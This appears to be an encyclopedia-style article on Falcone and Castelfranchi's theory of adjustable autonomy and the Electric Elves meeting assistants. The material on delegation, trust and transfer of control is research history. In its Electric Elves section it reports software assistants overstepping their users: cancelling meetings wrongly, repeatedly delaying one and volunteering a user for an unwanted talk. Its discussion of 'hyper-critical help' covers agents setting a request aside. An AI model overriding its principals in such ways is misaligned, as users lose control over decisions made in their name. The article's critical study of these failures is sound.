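# Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory of adjustable social autonomy

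## Delegation, help and autonomy: the groundwork of 1996 to 2000

The theory of adjustable social autonomy is an account of how much an agent acting for someone else should decide for itself, who may change that amount, and on what grounds. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by acting, such as a person, an organisation, a computer program or a robot. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two Italian cognitive scientists, published the theory in 2001. It belongs partly to psychology and partly to the study of multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs working together. It rests on an analysis of delegation and help that the two had developed over the previous five years.

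Falcone and Castelfranchi both worked in Rome for the National Research Council of Italy, first at its Institute of Psychology and later at its Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies. Castelfranchi, born in 1944, also taught cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence at the University of Siena. Their earliest joint publications on delegation include *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help* (1996), a short paper for the Italian association for artificial intelligence, and *Levels of help, levels of delegation and agent modeling*, written for a workshop in Portland, Oregon, in August 1996. *Delegation Conflicts* followed in 1997.

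Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, gave three reasons for wanting a theory of delegation. First, people commonly describe a software agent as carrying out tasks on behalf of a user, which means little without an account of what acting on another's behalf is. Second, they argued that autonomy comes in kinds and levels that correspond to those of delegation. Third, any theory of cooperation needs a pair of matching attitudes, one in the party that hands over a goal and one in the party that takes it on.

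### The problem in 1999

In March 1999 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium at Stanford University on agents with adjustable autonomy. The call for papers defined the term as "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation". The practical difficulty for participants was that an agent is most useful where nobody has to supervise it, but people made little use of the software assistants then available, partly because they distrusted them and disliked the feeling of losing control.

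*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi's symposium paper, described the difficulty in terms of dependence. Someone who could do a job alone but hands it over to save effort depends only weakly on the helper. Dependence is strong when the delegator lacks the up-to-date local knowledge, expertise, reaction speed or physical skill the job requires. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected agents to be useful mainly in cases of strong dependence, where the delegator has to leave the agent some autonomy because nobody else is in a position to decide. Even then the delegator cannot give up control entirely, partly for reasons of confidence and partly because goals, knowledge and competence are divided between the two, so the agent needs human collaboration and supervision just as the person needs the agent.

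Falcone and Castelfranchi proposed defining the levels of autonomy before asking how to move between them, and deriving those levels from a theory of delegation.

### Tasks, delegation and adoption

An agent A delegates when it needs or would like another agent, B, to do something and includes B's action in its own plan. In this analysis, a plan is a structure of actions and their results, in which larger actions break down into smaller ones. B adopts A's goal when B has that goal because A has it, and only for as long as A has it.

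Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world it brings about. They write Delegates(A B τ) for "A delegates the task τ to B" and Adopts(B A τ) for "B adopts the task τ for A". People usually mention only the action or only the result when they delegate. But delegating an action always includes delegating some result of it, and delegating a result includes delegating at least one action that produces it, even if A has no idea which action that will be.

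Delegation and help both consist of mental states: beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments. The parties need not communicate, and delegation can exist in only one party's mind. A person can in this sense delegate even to a simple device that has no mind.

The one-sided form is weak delegation, in which A merely exploits something that B will do anyway. Six conditions define it:

- A has the achievement of τ as a goal.
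- A believes that some other agent B has the power to achieve τ.
- A believes that B will achieve τ in time and, if B is an agent with a mind, that B intends to.
- A prefers to achieve τ through B.
- A has the goal that τ come about through B.
- A has the goal of not achieving τ itself.

A resident might leave the snow on a shared path because the neighbour clears it every morning. The resident wants a clear path, believes the neighbour can clear it and will, and prefers to leave the work to the neighbour. The resident therefore chooses to let the neighbour do it and not to shovel. The neighbour knows nothing of this. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resident's goal, two beliefs and preference the potential for relying on the neighbour, which they equate with the resident's trust in the neighbour. They call the two choices that follow the decision to rely on the neighbour.

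Strict delegation is based on an agreement between A and B. Before they agree, A has the goal, believes that B has the power to achieve it and prefers to achieve it through B, while B believes that it has this power. Once they agree, A and B mutually believe a longer set of propositions, meaning that each believes them, believes that the other believes them, and so on. A now believes that B will achieve the goal in time, and relies on B instead of acting itself. B knows that the goal is A's, intends to achieve it, and has a social commitment to A to do so. Because B must know of the reliance and accept the task, strict delegation requires a matching strict adoption, and Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the two as sides of one relation, the contract.

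The two definitions differ in where A's prediction that B will act comes from. In weak delegation, A must already expect B to act, on whatever evidence A has about B's habits. In strict delegation, this expectation is required only after the agreement, so the commitment can supply grounds for it that observation did not. Neither definition covers a resident who props the shovel against the neighbour's door, hoping that the neighbour will take the hint, because weak delegation excludes any influence on B, including a request, and strict delegation requires agreement.

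### What the delegator leaves open

As an illustration, suppose a traveller asks an assistant, either a person or a program, for help getting to a meeting. If the traveller specifies the 8:00 train, the class and the seat, and expects the assistant only to make the booking, the delegation is closed, which Falcone and Castelfranchi also call purely executive delegation. If the traveller says only "get me to the meeting by ten", the delegation is open, because the traveller has delegated a result or an abstract action and the assistant must find the plan. Most real requests fall somewhere between the two.

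Delegation can also leave open whether and when to act. An instruction such as "if it is the case, do it" leaves the delegee to work out which circumstances call for action. The traveller might say "book me a seat if it looks as if the train will fill up" and leave the assistant to judge the signs. Even when the delegator spells out the condition in full, the delegee still has to test whether it holds, and the test may itself take planning.

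A delegator may leave a task open for convenience or for lack of know-how, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on a third source, the delegator's ignorance of the world and how it changes. Some parts of a plan succeed only with knowledge available at the time and place of action, and a delegator who fixes everything in advance prevents the agent from using it. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) make the general claim that delegation cannot be fully specified if it is to exploit local knowledge and local adaptation. In the 1999 paper, they go further and find some openness in all delegation to an autonomous agent, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own movements as it performs them. On that reading, a completely closed delegation is a limiting case. The argument is conceptual and seems sound, but it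 proves only that some openness is unavoidable and doesn't establish how much is wise.

When a plan has several participants, a delegee who receives one part may know nothing of the rest, and a delegator who leaves that part open may never learn how the delegee carried it out. People and agents can therefore collaborate on a plan that none of them knows in full, though each part is known to at least one agent.

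In open delegation, an agent delegates an action along with some of the thinking about it: searching for a plan, applying it, and sometimes choosing between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these meta-actions. They define a delegee as having discretion about a task when some decision about it has passed to the delegee.

### Control and initiative

Control over a task includes feedback on its progress and the ability to intervene. The 1999 paper mainly analyses feedback, which means checking whether an action has succeeded or whether a state of the world still holds. Plans normally contain such checks, so delegating an action raises the question of who will carry out the checks that go with it. There are at least four possibilities. The delegee may check its own work, as when the assistant confirms that the railway has issued the ticket. A third party, such as the travel office,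 may do it. The delegator may keep the check and look at the ticket in person. Finally, nobody may check, in which case the traveller learns only on the platform whether the ticket was issued. The parties may agree on the arrangement openly, or it may follow from their roles or past dealings.

Falcone and Castelfranchi found the notion of initiative too broad and split it in two. An agent acts *motu proprio*, of its own accord, when it has accepted a task and chooses the right moment to perform it in response to its surroundings rather than a command from the delegator. This is an aspect of discretion, and it concerns timing, as when an assistant waits for cheap fares to appear before booking. An agent gives spontaneous or proactive help when it acts for someone unasked or does more than was requested, and it may anticipate what that person would have asked for. An assistant who notices a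 meeting in the calendar and offers to book a train that nobody has mentioned is taking the initiative about whether to help at all.

### Levels of help

A request may not match what the delegator needs. Falcone and Castelfranchi list several ways this happens: the requested action may be useful but impossible to carry out, useless, self-defeating, or dangerous to the delegator's other goals, or there may be a better way. The delegator's knowledge of the domain and of the helper is limited and sometimes wrong. A delegee who wants to help properly therefore has to consider the plan that the task belongs to, and the goals and interests behind that plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of adoption according to how far the delegee goes in doing this. The train bookings are an illustration that does not come from their paper.

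| Level | What the delegee does | The request to book the 8:00 train |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Adopts exactly the delegated task | Books the 8:00 |
| Overhelp | Goes beyond the delegated task without changing the delegator's plan | Books the 8:00, and a taxi from the station to the meeting |
| Critical help | Achieves the relevant results of the request by a different action or plan | Learns that track work will make the 8:00 late, and books the 7:30 |
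| Critical overhelp | Goes beyond the delegated task and also changes the plan | Books the 7:30 and the taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | Adopts a goal or interest that the delegator had not taken into account, and neither performs the requested action nor fully achieves its result | Sees that the traveller has a hospital appointment that morning, books no train and asks to move the meeting |

The 2000 article on conflicts adds sub help, which *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a study from Falcone's institute, defines as satisfying only a sub-goal of the delegated task. For example, an assistant might book only the first leg of the journey because that was all it could book. In the critical version, the delegee also changes the plan, for instance by booking a coach to that first stop.

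Whether an action counts as critical help or failure depends on how one describes the result. An assistant who books the 7:30 has produced the result if it is described as arriving in time for the meeting, but not if it is described as a seat on the 8:00. The definition refers to "relevant" results, but Falcone and Castelfranchi give no rule for identifying them. They do observe that the delegator and delegee may read the same specification at different levels of detail, which can lead to misunderstanding and conflict.

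Hyper-critical help raises a harder problem because the delegee sets the request aside. *Redefining User Expectations* gives a persuasive example in which a museum visitor asks a robot to plan a visit, and the robot detects an abnormal heart rate and calls a doctor. But the definition would equally cover an assistant who does not book a requested train because the traveller works too hard. The definition does not specify how sure the delegee must be of the interest it claims to serve, and classifying an act as help does not by itself justify it.

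All the levels above literal help require the delegee to recognise the delegator's goals and plans, reason about them and come up with alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that the more an agent can solve problems and choose between alternatives, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely the delegator is to get something other than what was expected. Open delegation has the same drawbacks.

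### Collaborative conflicts

When the delegee adopts something other than what the delegator meant to delegate, the two appear to be in conflict. The traveller wants the assistant to book the 8:00, and the assistant intends to do something else. Falcone and Castelfranchi call such a conflict collaborative if it arises from the delegee's wish to help the delegator better or more deeply. They leave aside misunderstandings of the request, conflicts arising from the delegee's personal interests, and disputes over who should monitor.

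Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that most collaborative conflicts resolve quickly because the delegee means to help and the delegator has normally entitled the delegee, explicitly or tacitly, to take such initiatives. Entitlement here means that both parties know, and know that the other knows, that the delegator is committed not to oppose the delegee's action and not to be astonished by it. For example, a traveller who has worked with the same assistant for years expects the assistant to choose a different train now and then.

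The delegator may object because of a lack of coordination. A plan has many parts, often carried out by several people, and a change that one of them makes alone can upset the rest. If the traveller had arranged to prepare the meeting with a colleague on board the 8:00, a seat on the 7:30 interferes with that. If the host has already sent a car, the taxi is a waste. The delegator may also disagree about what the delegee's action will achieve, for instance because the traveller knows from experience that the 7:30 misses its connection.

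Other objections concern the delegee's standing. Even if the 7:30 is the better train, the traveller may object that changing a booking exceeds an assistant's role. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected serious conflicts especially in organisations and between people in different roles, where the parties have to negotiate. They admitted that their analysis, which is built on plans, does not cover power and role.

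That admission weakens the claim that most conflicts are easily resolved. The claim relies on entitlement, which depends on roles and shared expectations that the plan-based analysis does not explain. Falcone and Castelfranchi also report no observations of how often delegators accept unrequested changes. The claim is plausible for two people with a long working relationship, but the common knowledge that entitlement requires may not yet exist between a person and an unfamiliar program.

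### How autonomy grows

"Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, in the sense that a delegee is more autonomous the fewer of the delegator's resources it needs for a task. It can also refer to what an agent may decide, and Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish three grades of this kind. An agent with executive autonomy makes decisions only about executing a plan that the delegator has fully specified. An agent with planning autonomy chooses its own plan for reaching the delegated goal. An agent with goal autonomy may have or find goals of its own.

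Autonomy is relative to another agent and to a particular matter. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* takes this idea from Castelfranchi's earlier work on dependence. An agent that depends on another to complete a task is not autonomous from that agent in that task, but may be in others. A travel assistant, for example, may be autonomous from its user in choosing trains but not in choosing hotels.

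The delegee's autonomy from the delegator in a given task then grows as the delegation becomes more open, as the delegator gives up more of the checks or passes them to the delegee, and as more decisions pass to the delegee. These three dimensions partly overlap, since an open task already brings decisions with it. Control is the most independent of them. For example, a traveller who stops looking at the tickets makes the assistant more autonomous without letting the assistant decide anything more. The scheme can be used to tell which changes increase autonomy, but it includes no measure of autonomy. It therefore gives no ranking between an assistant who may choose any train but must report every step and one who may book only the 8:00 but is never checked.

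Both the delegator and the delegee can therefore change the level of autonomy. The delegator does so by delegating more or less openly and by keeping or releasing control. The delegee does so by going beyond the request, or by doing less than asked when it lacks the competence or the conditions are wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) presented the model again in *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption* as a basis for adjustable autonomy. In 1999 they had described it as only a framework and had put off the question of how the levels shift during a task in response to intermediate results.

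Falcone and Castelfranchi also set goal autonomy aside. The delegee in these papers has discretion over plans, timing and checks but pursues no goals of its own, and they say that they leave out the conflicts such goals would cause. Much of their account of help depends on this assumption, because it allows them to treat a departure from the request as an attempt to serve the delegator. Without it, they could not rule out other motives, since an assistant with private reasons for preferring the 7:30 would make the same booking.

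## The 2001 theory: who changes an agent's autonomy, and why

By 2000 the scheme had levels of autonomy but no account of how an agent moves between them. In *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) asked when a change in what one agent has delegated to another also enlarges or restricts the delegee's autonomy, and at which level. A delegation can change without affecting the delegee's autonomy. If a traveller asks for the 9:00 train instead of the 8:00, for example, the assistant has as much to decide as before.

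Falcone and Castelfranchi described the work as "neither directly prescriptive nor simply descriptive". It was meant to provide concepts for analysing interaction with autonomous entities, not a formula for setting an agent's autonomy, so it should be judged by whether its distinctions separate cases that matter.

### Four components of autonomy

In 2001, Falcone and Castelfranchi named four components of autonomy. Openness and control carried over from 1999, while meta-autonomy and the strength of the delegation were new. They now called the freedom that openness gives "execution autonomy", which is confusing because "executive autonomy" had earlier meant the lowest grade of autonomy. Both the degree and the kind of control matter.

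Meta-autonomy is the delegee's freedom to open or reopen negotiation about the task. An assistant who may book only the 8:00, but may write back to question that choice, has little freedom in how to carry out the task but a good deal of meta-autonomy. A traveller who says "get me there by ten, and don't ring me" lets the assistant decide how to arrange the trip but not negotiate about it. An assistant without meta-autonomy who finds something wrong with an instruction must follow it anyway, depart from it without asking, or drop the task.

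The strength of a delegation depends on the interaction behind it. Falcone and Castelfranchi had already described the action exploited in weak delegation as fully autonomous. An agreement adds a commitment that the delegee can break. A neighbour who clears the shared path out of habit can stop without wronging anyone, unless they have promised to clear it. If strength comes in degrees, a resident who props a shovel against the neighbour's door falls between these cases, since a hint puts more pressure on the neighbour than silence but less than a contract.

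The components partly depend on one another. Meta-autonomy, for instance, does not apply in weak delegation, because the delegee does not know of any arrangement to renegotiate. It matters only once the parties have an agreement, and at that point the delegee has also given up some freedom by making a commitment.

### Changes by either party, in either direction

Falcone and Castelfranchi made three claims about adjustment. It is bilateral, because either the delegator or the delegee can change the delegee's autonomy. It is bidirectional, because autonomy can go up or down. It is multidimensional, because a change can affect one component of autonomy without affecting the others. The table illustrates the first two claims with the traveller and the assistant.

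| Who makes the change | More autonomy for the delegee | Less autonomy for the delegee |
|---|---|---|
| The delegator | After a year of good bookings, the traveller stops naming trains and gives only an arrival time | After a missed connection, the traveller asks to approve every itinerary before payment |
| The delegee | Told to book the 8:00, the assistant learns of track work and books the 7:30 | Told to choose a route through an unfamiliar country, the assistant finds two and asks the traveller to decide |

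The delegee's row connects the theory of adjustment to the older levels of help. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) call this connection strict in *Tuning the Collaboration Level with Autonomous Agents*. An assistant who books the 7:30 gives critical help and decides something the request had already settled.

Whether this is a change in autonomy depends on what the parties had understood beforehand. If the traveller had tacitly entitled the assistant to switch trains, the assistant used a freedom it already had; otherwise, it took a new one. The booking looks the same from outside in both cases, so a dispute about whether an agent overstepped will often be about whether it already had that freedom.

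The claim that autonomy has several dimensions matters because adjustments can move them in opposite directions. A traveller might let the assistant choose any train but also ask for a message after each step, which widens openness and tightens control. It is therefore useful to ask which component changed and whether it was the one that needed changing. Asking whether the assistant became more or less autonomous overall would be misleading.

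### Trust and the delegator's reasons

In 1999 Falcone and Castelfranchi had concluded that a theory of adjustable autonomy would have to combine their account of delegation with an account of trust. They argued that trust determines both whether to delegate and how much to leave to the delegee. A delegator who leaves open how a task is done must trust the delegee to find a plan, choose between alternatives, persist with the choice, secure the resources and check its own work. A delegator who doubts only some of these capabilities takes back only the corresponding part of the task, such as the planning, the checking or a particular decision.

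The 2001 paper attributes the delegator's adjustments to a "crisis of trust". In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) analysed trust as a set of beliefs held in relation to a goal. As in the definition of weak delegation, the delegator believes that the delegee can and will produce the result and, if the delegee has a mind, that it intends to. The delegator also believes that it needs the delegee, or at least does better by relying on it, and that the goal will be achieved. If the delegee has a mind, the delegator must also believe that the delegee will stick to its intention and knows it can do the job.

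Some of these beliefs are about the delegee and some are about the world. Strict trust is trust in the delegee's competence and willingness. Broad trust, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call global, also includes beliefs about the circumstances, such as whether the delegee will have the opportunity and resources to act and whether anything will interfere. A traveller can have complete strict trust in an assistant and still doubt that anyone could find a seat on the day before a holiday.

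Castelfranchi and Falcone were arguing against a tradition in economics and game theory that equates trust with an estimated probability. The economist Oliver Williamson had contended that the notion of trust adds nothing to the analysis of commercial risk. They agreed that it would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but held that the probability is derived from beliefs, which matter separately. Two people facing the same overall risk may decide differently if one doubts the delegee and the other doubts the circumstances. The remedies also differ, since bad circumstances call for safeguards, guarantees and better infrastructure, while doubts about the delegee call for work on its motivation or competence.

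The argument about remedies is the stronger one, and it applies directly to adjusting autonomy. Suppose bookings keep failing because the railway's website crashes. A traveller who sees only a falling success rate may start to check the assistant's choices more closely, which restricts the assistant without fixing the website.

Castelfranchi and Falcone nevertheless gave trust a number. They defined the degree of trust of a delegator X in a delegee Y for a task τ as a product:

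DoT(X, Y, τ) = C(opportunity) × C(ability) × C(will do)

Here C is the credibility that X gives to each of the beliefs that Y will have the opportunity to act, is able to act, and will act. For a delegee with a mind, C(will do) is the product of the credibility of Y's intention and the credibility of Y's persistence. Because every factor is at most one, the product cannot exceed the smallest factor, and each additional doubt lowers it further. Four beliefs held at 0.95 each give a degree of trust of about 0.81.

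Multiplying the credibilities assumes they are independent. This fits poorly with another part of the paper, where Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a capable delegee can create opportunities and cope with obstacles, and that a view of the environment can alter the view of the delegee. The formula is therefore best read as a simple model of how doubts combine.

Trust varies by degrees, but a delegator either delegates or doesn't, so the model needs a threshold of trust for delegating. Castelfranchi and Falcone make this threshold depend partly on the individual, because people differ in how much risk they accept. They also allow a separate limit on acceptable damage, so a delegator may refuse to delegate when failure would be intolerable, however unlikely it is and however large the possible gain.

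A crisis of trust does not explain every adjustment, because the threshold of trust required can also change. Suppose the traveller's next journey is to a job interview. The traveller trusts the assistant and the railway as much as before, but now wants to see the ticket because this journey requires more trust. The word "crisis" also suits a loss of confidence better than the slow gain that leads a delegator to stop checking. It would be more accurate to say that delegators adjust autonomy when their trust changes relative to what the task requires. The 2001 paper leaves room for this, since it sets out to analyse only some of the reasons for adjustment.

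A delegator's adjustment can also be a mistake. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that an overconfident delegator may delegate too openly to an agent who cannot plan, or fail to check its work. A delegator with too little confidence checks too much, which takes time and causes conflicts, and gives instructions so detailed that the delegee cannot use its intelligence or local information. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that a delegator should stop gathering evidence about a delegee when the effort of gathering more would outweigh its value to the decision. This is sound in principle, but the delegator has to estimate the value of evidence before seeing it.

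### Why a delegee changes its own autonomy

According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, a delegee adjusts its own autonomy because it disagrees with the delegator's trust. It has more or less confidence than the delegator, either in itself or in the external circumstances. For example, an assistant that knows the timetable better than the traveller supposes may choose a train it was told to avoid, while one that doubts its grasp of a foreign ticketing system may ask for instructions. An assistant may also hand a decision back because a strike has made every choice risky, or skip a planned check because the line is running normally.

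The delegee's view of the circumstances often deserves more weight than its view of its own skill. If the assistant and the delegator disagree about track work, the assistant probably has better evidence because its local knowledge is more recent. It has no similar advantage in judging its own skill. A delegee that overrates itself will widen its autonomy where the delegator would have reason to narrow it, and it may do so while trying to cooperate.

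The two parties' adjustments also affect each other. Since the delegator's trust includes a belief that the delegee is self-confident, an assistant that admits doubt gives the traveller a reason to trust it less on that point. The traveller may then take back more than the assistant wanted to return. But an assistant that reliably reports its doubts also gives the traveller reason to leave it alone when it reports none.

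### Feedback and intervention

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002), in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, applied their analysis of control to adjustable autonomy. The delegator can get feedback by watching the delegee or from reports the delegee sends. Feedback may come at regular intervals, as when the traveller asks for news every hour, or after each phase of the work, as when the assistant reports after choosing a train and again after paying. Feedback after each phase can catch an error before the next step builds on it, but the delegator must know enough about the plan to specify the phases, and may not in a very open delegation.

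Intervention takes five forms in their analysis:

- Stopping ends the task, as when the traveller calls off the booking.
- Substitution moves all or part of the task to the party who intervenes, as when the traveller takes over and buys the ticket.
- Correction changes the task itself, for example from a train booking to a flight booking.
- Respecification makes the task more or less constrained, as when a traveller who had asked for any morning train names one.
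- Repair leaves the task as it was and adds whatever action the goal still needs, such as a taxi between two stations to save a tight connection.

These forms of intervention affect autonomy very differently. Substitution removes the delegee's decisions about the part of the task it covers, while repair can leave all of the delegee's decisions in place. Respecification can reduce autonomy or increase it. For example, a delegator who discovers that the named train is full may let the assistant choose any other. A delegator can therefore intervene in the middle of a task to give the delegee more autonomy.

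*Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) also distinguishes two functions of control. Influencing control aims to prevent violations and mistakes by the delegee. Correcting control aims to prevent failure or damage after a violation or mistake. An assistant who knows that the traveller will read the itinerary may take more care over it, which is influence. If the traveller then catches a wrong date, that is correction. This kind of influence works only if the delegee is aware of the control and responds to it, whereas correction can work even on a device with no awareness.

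### Whether control replaces trust or increases it

Castelfranchi and Falcone call control antagonistic to strict trust, since people check on those they do not trust, but they also maintain that control completes strict trust. When a delegator's trust in the delegee's competence and willingness is too low to justify delegating, control can raise broad trust to the required level. They add that control can increase strict trust itself by making the delegee more willing or more effective.

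An example with invented figures shows how both claims can hold. Suppose the traveller gives the assistant a 0.9 chance of performing well and puts the chance of good conditions at 0.8. If the assistant's performance and the conditions are independent, the booking succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the traveller requires at least 0.8, they will not delegate.

Now suppose that the traveller checks the booking in time and can repair half of the failures. The chance of failure was 0.28, so repair recovers 0.14 and raises the chance of success to 0.86, which is above the threshold. Repairing two failures in seven would have been enough. Control has made up for the shortage of broad trust, while the traveller's strict trust in the assistant is still 0.9.

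Influencing control would do less here. Even if supervision made the assistant perfect, the conditions would limit the chance of success to 0.8, which only just meets the threshold. If the figures were reversed, with the assistant at 0.8 and the conditions at 0.9, supervision that raised the assistant's performance to 0.9 would bring the chance of success to 0.81, which is enough without any repairs. The overall probability before control is 0.72 in both cases, which supports the earlier argument that a delegator needs more information than a single probability provides.

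Castelfranchi and Falcone say that control can make a delegee either more reliable or less reliable, depending on the circumstances. In the original example, constant checking could distract the assistant until its chance of performing well fell from 0.9 to 0.75. If half of the failures were still repaired, the chance of success would be exactly at the 0.8 threshold, and any further decline would put delegation below it again.

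The claim that control can either raise or lower trust is therefore coherent, but it is compatible with any outcome until someone specifies the circumstances. The theory explains how each effect might come about, but only observation can show how large each one is. According to the theory, control also requires new trust, for instance in whoever carries it out. The example hides this requirement in its figure of one half, which is itself a judgement about how often the traveller will notice a failure in time and correct it.

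Whether control reduces the assistant's autonomy depends on the alternative. Compared with an unchecked delegation, the assistant has lost some freedom from control, since the traveller now sees its work and can step in. It may still choose the train, so openness is unchanged unless the traveller's repairs turn into new instructions. But without control, the traveller would not have delegated at 0.72 and the assistant would have had nothing to decide, so compared with that case, control has given it autonomy. Delegators who can either check the result or dictate the plan have a reason to prefer checking, because it lets the delegee keep using its local knowledge.

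### Asking, informing and acting

Falcone and Castelfranchi end their 2001 analysis with what they call preliminary hints about the protocols that adjustment requires. A protocol here is an agreed procedure for communicating and responding. It must specify whether a delegee that sees reason to change its task should ask first, act and inform the delegator, or simply act.

The earlier account of conflicts suggests how to divide these cases. An assistant should ask before switching to the 7:30 train if the change might upset the traveller's other arrangements or exceed its role. If the traveller has already authorized it to switch trains, it can do so and then tell the traveller, who still needs to know when to leave home. It doesn't need to message the traveller about choices that are within its discretion and don't affect anyone else's part of the plan, such as which website to use.

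Delegators also need a procedure. A traveller who starts checking itineraries without saying so gains nothing from influencing control, because the assistant does not know about the check and keeps working under terms that no longer apply. If the traveller announces the check, the assistant can object, if it has the meta-autonomy to do so.

These divisions work as long as the delegator can answer in time. If the 7:30 has one seat left and the traveller is asleep, the assistant may lose the seat by waiting for an answer, or may spoil an arrangement it knows nothing about by acting without one. The 2001 concepts describe what could be lost in each case, but they include no method for weighing the harm from waiting against the harm from a wrong decision.

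## Calculating when to hand over a decision: Tambe, Scerri and others, 1999 to 2004

While Falcone and Castelfranchi were developing their concepts, a group at the University of Southern California was looking for a way to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from a wrong decision. The group needed this for Electric Elves, a system of software assistants for the group's own members. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) gives the fullest account of this work. Each member had an assistant, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for research talks, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It could reach its user through a workstation, handheld computer or mobile phone. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the user is the delegator and Friday the delegee.

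Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user's answer was usually more reliable than Friday's, but took about five minutes on average to arrive from a workstation and an hour from a handheld computer. While Friday waited, the other participants might already be in the meeting room. If it decided without the user and was wrong, it could tell them that a user who was on the way would not attend.

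### The first design and its failures

In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) described a prototype assistant that learned from its user's choices. When the user was going to be late, the assistant proposed a remedy, such as a five-minute delay, and asked whether it should check with the user before making such decisions in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are sequences of tests on facts such as the user's location and the number of participants. One tree chose the remedy, and the other decided whether to ask the user first.

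Five people tried the prototype for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of them. The first user's assistant stopped making errors after ten meetings, and the user gave it full autonomy. The second user's assistant kept making errors, and the user gave it none. Falcone and Castelfranchi's account of trust would predict this, though two users is a very small sample. The comparison was also uneven, because the second assistant had only ten meetings to learn from and its user tended to choose a different remedy each time.

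A more serious problem appeared when the second tree led Friday to ask and the user did not reply. Friday waited indefinitely, while the other participants waited in the meeting room. The group therefore added a time-out, after which Friday acted on its own if the user had not answered within five minutes. Performance improved, but round-the-clock use led to four failures that Scerri and colleagues describe as dramatic:

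- Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to decide.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, after another overgeneralisation and another time-out.

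In the repeated delays, Friday applied a learned rule correctly every time, but the rule dealt with one delay at a time and left out the nuisance to the other participants. The time-out was faulty because it gave the decision back to Friday whenever the user was silent, even if Friday could not decide well.

### Planning a sequence of handovers

Earlier methods mostly treated the handover as a single choice between asking and acting. Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut, for example, compared the expected value of acting, doing nothing and asking, but did not allow for a user who failed to answer in time. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. Some steps give a person or an agent control of the decision, and others change the arrangements with the rest of the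 team, usually to gain time.

They write H for giving control to the human user, A for the agent deciding for itself, and D for changing the arrangements, such as delaying the meeting. A number in brackets is a time limit, so H(5)A means the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself, which is what the failed time-out did. In the strategy HDA, the agent asks, delays the meeting if no answer comes, and decides for itself if there is still no answer.

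Four inputs determine what a strategy is worth:

- Decision quality is the expected value of a decision by the user or by the agent, including the cost of possible mistakes.
- The chance of a reply depends on how much time has passed, and in Electric Elves it also depended on where the user was.
- The cost of waiting is the harm to the team from having no decision yet. It normally rises until some deadline and then stops rising.
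- The cost of changing the schedule is the price of a D step. In return, the cost of waiting falls back to an earlier level. Delaying a meeting by 15 minutes at its starting time, for example, makes indecision only as costly as it was 15 minutes before the start.

The expected utility of a strategy is its average value over all the times at which a decision might come. If the strategy contains no D step, the formula is

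EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

where P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. For a strategy of asking first and acting at time T if there is no reply, the formula has two parts:

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(H, t) − W(t)] dt + (1 − p) × [Q(A, T) − W(T)]

Here p is the chance that the user replies before T. The first part covers the cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers those where the agent has to decide.

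The example of the sleeping traveller can be worked through with invented figures. Suppose the assistant's choice of train is worth 6 and the traveller's is worth 10. Waiting reduces the value by 1 if the traveller replies and by 2 if time runs out. If the chance of a reply is 0.6, asking first is worth 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (6 − 2) = 7.0, which is more than the 6 from acting at once. If the traveller is probably asleep and the chance is only 0.2, asking first is worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, so the assistant should act at once. The two options are worth the same when the chance of a reply is 0.4.

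The same figures can be used to work out when gaining time is worthwhile. If paying the railway to hold the seat until morning raised the chance of a reply from 0.2 to 0.6, with the other figures unchanged, any fee below 1 would be worth paying.

Scerri and colleagues used the model to show that an agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the cost of waiting does not accelerate, the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. In the case they plotted, a delay was most valuable when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high, because extra time makes little difference if the user is unlikely to reply or is about to answer anyway. They also showed that no single strategy is best in every situation, so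 a fixed rule such as H(5)A will sometimes do badly.

### How Friday chose, and what users could forbid

The new Friday used a Markov decision process to choose between strategies as circumstances changed. This kind of model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A standard algorithm then works out the best action in every state. The model for a meeting had about 2,800 states, which combined features such as the user's location, the time left before the meeting and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend.

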